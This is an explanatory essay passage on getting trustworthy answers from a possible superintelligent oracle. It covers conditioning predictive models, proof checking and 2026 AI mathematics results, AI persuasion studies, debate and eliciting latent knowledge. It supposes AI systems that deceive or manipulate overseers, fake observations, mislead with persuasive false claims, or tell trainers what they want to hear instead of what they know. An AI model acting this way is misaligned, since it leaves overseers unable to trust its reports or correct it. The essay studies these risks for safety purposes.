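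Small changes to a condition can greatly change a model's output. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, which is probably what most documents with that title would say. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, a research group, the model at least seemed to attempt a solution. Adding a date may not have the intended effect. GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be fakes, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Given a report dated 2031, a model might therefore predict what someone today would write while pretending to be in 2031. Training on text with reliable labels for date and source might help.

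The asker controls only what the model observes. The hospital can show the model a report stating that the team used no AI, but the model may still infer that the statement is false. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players were probably two exceptional humans, but by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a computer. Likewise, the better the research that the hospital requests, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. If the model predicts that some future AIs will be hostile and deceptive, its best prediction of the report may be what a hostile AI would write to manipulate the hospital. The resulting advice could be bad even if the model doesn't share that aim and isn't superintelligent, just as advice from a person trying hard to imitate a hostile superintelligence would be bad.

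Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding conditions that make powerful AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys computer chip factories. The asker doesn't have to want the disaster, because it happens only in the predicted world. But improbable conditions create a different danger. Suppose the model assigns a 0.1% chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists in secret. In the worst case, such a system could fake any observation the hospital specifies, so even a very unlikely report wouldn't be evidence against the system's existence.

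Suppose also that the model sees a 30% chance that someone builds a powerful AI during the five years. Such an AI would produce a report of a cure half of the time, while people working alone would produce one 2% of the time. The hospital could add either of two conditions, and each would cut the chance of a new AI to 1%. The first, an international halt to AI development, has a 50% chance of happening. The second, a worldwide disaster, has a 1% chance. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities for who wrote the report:

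| Added condition | People | A new AI | A hidden AI that already exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 91% | 1% |
| A halt to AI development (50% likely) | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| A worldwide disaster (1% likely) | 16% | 4% | 80% |

The probable condition helps a lot. The improbable one nearly rules out a new AI, but it also makes the whole story so unlikely that a hidden AI becomes the best explanation. The chance of a hidden AI therefore limits how unlikely a condition can safely be. That limit depends on the probabilities the model assigns, which the hospital may not know. The model might, for example, assign a far lower probability to nuclear war than the hospital does.

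The other remedies have similar limits. A developer could train only on older text, written when a hidden superintelligence was less plausible, but the model would then lack recent medical knowledge. The hospital could request many short projects instead of one long one, but if each had an independent 1% chance of coming from a hostile AI, 100 projects would have a 63% chance of including at least one from a hostile AI. The hospital also couldn't safely use one predicted report as the starting point for the next, because a year of research that appears overnight is even harder to explain without an AI. Removing all AI-written text from the training data might not be enough, since an AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.

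Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking the model which conditions to use, a version of "What should I ask you?" They think this is a better starting point than asking for the whole solution. Their reason is that people are more likely to make progress on wording questions than on the hardest problem in the field, so the answer could more plausibly have been written by a human. But the asker still needs a reason to believe that the model is predicting a person. The predicted researchers might also conclude that no safe wording exists.

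Hubinger and colleagues' most practical advice is to ask for less. The hospital could request a report on one year of work, then two, then five, and stop when the reports stop improving. Asking for more after that increases the danger without improving the report, because the model is already doing the best it can. They expect careful conditions to work, at most, for what a group of highly capable people could achieve in ideal circumstances over perhaps five years, since anything that no human group could have written must have come from something else.

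All of this assumes that the model is a predictor of text. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure when that description still fits a model trained on people's ratings, and developers now rely much more on training with rewards. Their evidence about AI authors is also thin. In one example, GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI by stating that an AI had written it, though its extra training may have made that more likely. The argument is a good reason for caution about requests for superhuman research, but no one can work out from it how often a current model would predict a hostile author.

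### Scenarios, and the effects they leave out

Byrnes's version of the request, in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, asks for the least improbable scenario in which someone finds a cure. It doesn't name a team, so it allows any route to a cure, and people could also use it with predictors that have a concept of themselves. Byrnes added the condition that the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle, and Hubinger and colleagues later analysed conditions of this kind.

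A search for the most probable scenario can return one that isn't very useful. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a laboratory announces a cure that later proves not to work, and a 1% chance that one finds a cure that does. If the request requires only an announcement, the search will return the failed cure. The search also tends to return vague scenarios, because each added detail makes a scenario less probable. "Researchers combine two existing drugs" is always at least as likely as a scenario that names the two drugs, so the hospital has to specify how much detail it needs.

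A scenario can also leave out a disastrous side effect, such as the plague in Byrnes's example. The follow-up questions he recommended need as much care as the original. "Is it safe?" leaves the system to decide which harms count. "What percentage of treated patients would die of any cause within a year?" covers anything that kills patients in that time, including harms no doctor has thought of. To detect a plague, the hospital would also have to ask about deaths among people who never took the treatment.

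When the hospital asks about side effects, it also has to drop the condition that the treatment succeeded. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a compound damages the heart, and that a harmful compound would pass its trial 5% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time. If the question assumes that the trial succeeds, the correct answer for the chance of heart damage is (0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 2%. But the hospital hasn't run the trial, so its first patients face a 20% chance.

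Armstrong warned that his two oracle designs rule out long discussions to clarify what a question means, so the hospital would have to plan its follow-up questions in advance. If the same system answers all of them, it may remember the treatment it proposed and give answers consistent with it. Asking about several compounds at once in a separate session would make that harder.

### Who may ask what

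A well-worded question can serve a bad purpose, which was Bostrom's worry about oracles in general. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that some answers might also be dangerous in themselves. One example from the contest is Wei Dai's "hacking/phishing assistant", which predicts how a person or computer would respond to a deceptive message. The question has a clear quantity, and its answers have a fixed form and are easy to score. A poisoner could also replace "pass this trial" with "kill without leaving a trace" in the hospital's question about ten compounds.

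LawZero proposes restricting what users can ask. Fornasiere and colleagues, who also want access to be regulated, are optimistic that two rules might be enough for a safe public version of the Scientist AI. Users could ask questions only in the form that the training data reserves for facts, and they couldn't ask how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist in their position would do to make LSD. Another copy of the system would screen out such questions, along with any whose answers were likely to cause serious harm.

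These rules would allow the question about ten compounds, since the chance that a drug works is a matter of fact. They would forbid asking what a team would report after five years, and probably Byrnes's scenario too, because it describes what scientists do. This would exclude the kind of question that won Armstrong's main prize. It would also protect people from answers that a predicted expert, or a predicted AI, might have shaped to serve its own goals. But users would have to find their own candidate treatments, or rely on the part of the Scientist AI that proposes hypotheses.

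The line between facts and behaviour is also hard to draw. Whether a bank fails depends on what its depositors do, and whether a drug works outside a trial depends partly on whether patients remember to take it. A strict filter would block both questions, but a loose one would let a user split a forbidden request into factual steps, such as whether heating one chemical with another produces a third. The filter would then have to assess the whole series, since each step might look harmless on its own. Even a single question can be hard to judge, because a toxicologist and a poisoner could use the same words to ask what dose of a drug is fatal, and the filter would need information about who was asking.

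## Checking an answer that people could not have found

Once the hospital has an answer, it has to decide whether to rely on it. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly work out which two primes multiply to give 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 does. If every answer from a superintelligence were like this, people could use its work without trusting it. Unfortunately, questions differ a great deal in how well people can check the answers:

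| Question | What can settle it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does this theorem follow from the axioms? | A proof-checking program | A formal theorem that doesn't mean what the asker intended |
| Will this bank fail within a year? | Waiting a year | Misjudged risks of rare events |
| Does this compound shrink tumours? | A trial | Harms that are rare, delayed or unmeasured |
| Should the hospital offer a painful treatment that adds two months of life? | No test; people have to weigh the reasons | A bad argument that persuades them |

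### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal proof is the strongest of these checks. Someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. It makes no difference who wrote the proof or how long it is. Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, according to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). A person reading one line every ten seconds would need more than 36,000 hours. With the checker, people only have to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on, and confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and never uses "sorry", a keyword that lets Lean programmers leave a step unproved.

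A superintelligence might exploit a fault in the proof checker, though running the proof through a second, independently written checker would make that harder. The more common problem is that the formal theorem may not mean what people think it means. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, someone asks an AI to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean, and it writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements have proofs, so checking the proof will not reveal the mistake.

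Other mistranslations are harder to notice. A standard Lean function returns the smallest member of a set of whole numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Suppose the hospital has a formal model of how a drug behaves in the body, and wants a proof that the lowest effective dose is harmless. If no dose is effective, the function returns a dose of zero, which is harmless. The proof would pass, and the hospital might conclude that it had a safe and effective drug.

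Such errors have already occurred on a large scale. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean code. In its paper, Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a Lean user who examined that book could not find a single accurate formalisation. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

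They also prove that no program can always decide whether a passage of mathematics has a faithful translation, because a definition may depend on a question that no program can answer. Their example is contrived, and this limit on the worst cases doesn't prevent people from checking a particular theorem. People can avoid much of the difficulty by writing the formal statement themselves before they ask for a proof.

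Even when the formal theorem is right, checking its proof doesn't show that an accompanying explanation in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. They asked Astra to write this argument in Lean. Astra instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, which did not confirm the original argument.

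In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. It published a written proof and a Lean proof, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. For example, one bound is stated with four extra derivatives of a function in the written proof but needs five in the Lean proof, which therefore proves something weaker. They say the Lean proof doesn't establish that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

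### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

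OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. One of the withdrawn manuscripts contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which are the majority.

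Reading the manuscripts is slow work. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes how Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty in his own field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that the proof has a Lean certificate, but that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without an AI's help. She had GPT-6 Astra assemble one of the main claims from statements scattered through the text. A reader in that position is relying on one AI to explain another's work, although the Lean proof limits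 how far a wrong explanation could mislead her about whether the theorem is true.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The failures help readers judge results that have no formal proof. Suppose the model solved 360 of 4,000 problems and produced a convincing but false proof for 1% of the others. About 36 of its 396 apparent solutions, or one in eleven, would then be false. At 5%, about a third would be false. A valid Lean proof, by contrast, is equally sound however many other attempts failed.

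The most instructive check so far was of a later proof, which OpenAI announced on 26 October. The announcement said it proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. This is the first half of another million-dollar problem. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version has about a million lines. Five outside physicists compared the formal theorem with the problem it was supposed to solve, which Lean can't do, and on 10 November they declared themselves satisfied. They relied on Lean to check the proof itself. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

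People might use proofs from a superintelligence in a similar way. They would know that a theorem was true without knowing why, which is enough if they only want to apply it. Knowing only that a theorem is true is much less useful for mathematicians, who often want to use the ideas in a proof elsewhere.

Independent checking also depends on who does it. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians had recommended against giving selected people early access, because a company could choose sympathetic reviewers and gain credibility from their reputations. OpenAI still let its chosen committee see the Yang–Mills proof first. It published another result together with its Lean proof. This was a disproof of a widely held belief about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and two of the researchers who had proposed that belief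 in 1999 agreed to help check it.

### Theorems and the questions people want answered

A theorem-proving oracle could be unusually safe because nobody would need to read anything it wrote. People would write the theorem, and a simple program could check the oracle's proof, print "proved" and delete the proof. Arbital accepts that people might be able to build a safe system like this for theorems of set theory, but objects that "we can't see how to use that capability to save the world."

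The events of 2026 partly support the objection. Many of the new results are remarkable mathematics but have little immediate use. One is a faster way to multiply very large whole numbers, which broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. According to Aaronson, it lowers the exponent of a logarithm in the running time from 1 to roughly 0.9999999999999, too little to noticeably speed up any real calculation.

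Other theorems could matter more. The hospital might want a proof that an insulin pump's software can never deliver more than the set dose, and an oracle that could prove such things about any program would also be valuable for security. But no axioms state what a new compound does inside a patient. A proof can show what follows from a model of the body, but its conclusion about a patient is only as reliable as the model. The objection is strongest for questions about how people should deal with superintelligence itself, because nobody knows how to express those as theorems.

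### Forecasts and designs

Forecasts about the world need no formal language, but people have to wait for the outcomes. As with a system's reports of confidence, people can judge its forecasts only by its record over many questions, and for rare dangers that record has to be very long. Suppose an oracle gives each of 100 projects a 1% chance of ending in disaster, when the true chance is 3%. There is still about a 19% chance that at most one project will end in disaster, in which case the oracle will look accurate. If a single disaster could kill everyone, people can't wait to collect a record.

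People can test a design without waiting for events to prove it right or wrong. If the design is for a drug, for example, they can make the compound, give it to volunteers, and observe the results without understanding how the superintelligence thought of it. This is the best reason to ask a superintelligence for inventions instead of opinions. However, a test covers only the conditions and effects that the testers chose. If a compound kills one patient in 10,000, a trial with 300 patients has a 97% chance of recording no deaths from it.

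Tests protect better against honest mistakes than against deliberate harm, because a designer who wanted to cause harm could choose flaws that tests are less likely to find. The compound might be dangerous only in combination with a common painkiller that the trial excluded, or only after five years. Testers can look for hidden flaws by varying the conditions at random, but they can't try every combination, and a superintelligence could probably predict which ones they would try.

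### Why a convincing answer is weak evidence

The hospital can't run a trial to decide whether it should offer a painful treatment that extends life by two months. It can check the facts behind a recommendation, such as the size of the benefit, but people have to decide how much those facts matter. Experiments on persuasion suggest that it would be a mistake to accept the answer that comes with the best arguments, though people may be tempted to.

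*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. Participants in the main experiments rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

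The AI remained 4.1 points ahead even after coaching, in which the debaters practised against it and saw what it would have written at key moments in their earlier conversations. It lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length. Without these limits, it replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. It also made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits.

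False claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a hospital usually acts on advice within days.

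The effect extended to donations in another experiment, where participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The persuaders in the policy experiments argued for assigned positions, so the study doesn't measure how often people would accept a wrong answer to a factual question. It does show that people's feeling of having learned something depends little on whether it was true. Suppose a superintelligence could get doctors to accept 95% of its true answers and 90% of its false ones. If half its answers were true, the doctors' acceptance of an answer would raise the chance that it was true from 50% to only about 51%. Their acceptance would be better evidence if the system were less persuasive, because they would reject more of its false answers.

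Shorter and slower answers may help, since limiting the AI removed its advantage over the experts. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as a trained debater, and nobody pointed out to the participants which of the 37 claims were false.

### Two systems before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to supply that opponent in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, taking turns to make short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

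Suppose one system claims that a compound is safe and supports this with ten simpler claims. If the compound isn't safe, at least one of the ten must be false, or the ten together must fail to support the conclusion. A second system points out the flaw, and the first has to defend that part of the argument with more claims. This continues until they reach a claim simple enough for a doctor to check, such as that a laboratory record contains a certain number. If every claim rested on ten others for six levels, the full argument would contain more than a million claims, but the doctor would follow only one chain of six.

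Irving and colleagues compared this with results from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. A judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can solve few problems alone. With one adviser, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions have a short proof. With two competing advisers, the judge can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. The comparison assumes that the advisers play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes, which is unlikely in practice.

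The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two systems took turns revealing pixels to argue for different digits, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels, but they couldn't lie about a pixel's value.

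Later experiments used language. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges had not read the story, but could see whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, whereas a single adviser might mislead people more as it became more persuasive.

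Debate gave weaker results on other tasks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested it on mathematics, programming, logic and science as well as reading. Debate was better than a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. But when the debaters had no text that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Both studies used models that are now old, so the exact figures may have changed. A more serious limitation is that debate worked best when the debaters had read something the judge had not. A superintelligence's advantage would come mostly from reasoning in ways the judge can't follow, and a genuine quotation can't settle a disagreement about that reasoning.

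### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate also depends on the honest debater being able to find the false claim. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described cases where the honest debater can't, and called them obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater gives an argument with many steps, and at least one step is wrong, but neither debater knows which.

Suppose a false argument has 100 steps and exactly one error. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from experience with similar compounds, but every step looks fine. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 99% chance of picking a correct one and losing. The judge can't solve this by rejecting all long arguments, because many true conclusions need them. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is, so such an argument may be much easier to write than to refute.

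Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) changed the rules of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The roles resemble the generator and estimator in LawZero's design, but here the two systems compete.

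In the example with 100 steps, the estimator could give every step a 99% chance of being correct. If it treated the steps as independent, the chance that all 100 were correct would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover would fail to establish its conclusion, even though nobody had found the error. To establish it, the prover would have to show that some of the estimates were too low, which is difficult if it doesn't know where the error is either.

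An honest prover with a long, fragile argument would have the same difficulty. So the guarantee that an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than its opponent holds only if true claims have stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates hardly change the conclusion. Five separate lines of evidence that a compound is safe could form a stable argument if any three would be enough, but a chain of 100 delicate deductions would not. Mathematics contains many such chains, but a proof checker can verify them. It is less clear how many important conclusions in medicine or politics have stable arguments. The result is a theorem about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show that training would produce honest ones.

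### The diamond and the camera

A debate can bring out a fact only if one of the systems states it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined the more basic problem of getting one system to report what it knows. In their example, an AI system operates the defences of a vault that contains a diamond, and people watch the diamond through a camera.

A system that chooses its actions by how good the camera image will look may find actions that protect the diamond, or ones that let a thief put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system's predictions might depend on which of these happens. For instance, it could have inferred that a thief is carrying the diamond down the corridor, which people who see only the image would not know.

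The obvious remedy is to train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People look at many recordings, give the answer they believe, and reward the system for matching it. Two very different ways of answering would do well. The system could report what it knows about the diamond, or it could predict what a person would believe after watching the recording:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Reports what it knows | Predicts what people believe |
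|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief leaves a photograph at the lens | The diamond | No | Yes |

Suppose people label 10,000 recordings, and a photograph fools them in ten. A system that reports what it knows would match 9,990 of their labels, while one that predicts their beliefs would match all 10,000, so training on approval would favour the second. If people removed every recording they had doubts about, leaving only correct labels, both systems would match every label, and training would still not favour the honest one.

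Better inspection helps, but only up to a point. People could add a scale under the stand, or open the vault by hand on one night in a hundred and use what they find as the label. Training would then penalise a system that predicts only what people believe from the camera, but not one that predicts what people would believe after the best inspection they can make. The second system's answers would differ from an honest system's only when even that inspection fails, which is when people most need the system's knowledge.

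Christiano and colleagues consider cases in which reporting honestly is more complicated than predicting what people would conclude. In those cases, training that favoured simpler systems might not produce the honesty developers hoped for. An honest system has to translate its own representation of the world into human terms. A superintelligence might represent matter in a way that has no simple connection to words like "diamond", and the translation might get harder as its science improved. Predicting what a guard would conclude from a recording wouldn't get harder in the same way. Rewarding answers that need less computation has a similar problem, because the honest answer could need more.

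For the hospital, the camera is a set of trial results and the diamond is the patients' health. A compound might improve every measurement that doctors take while slowly damaging something they don't measure. A system trained on doctors' approval could know this and still answer that the compound is safe, because a careful doctor would conclude that from the results. Asking the system whether it is sure wouldn't help if its self-reports had also been trained on doctors' approval. A debate could help if an opponent knew about the damage and could name a blood test that would reveal it, but the hospital would still have to be able to run the test and understand the result.
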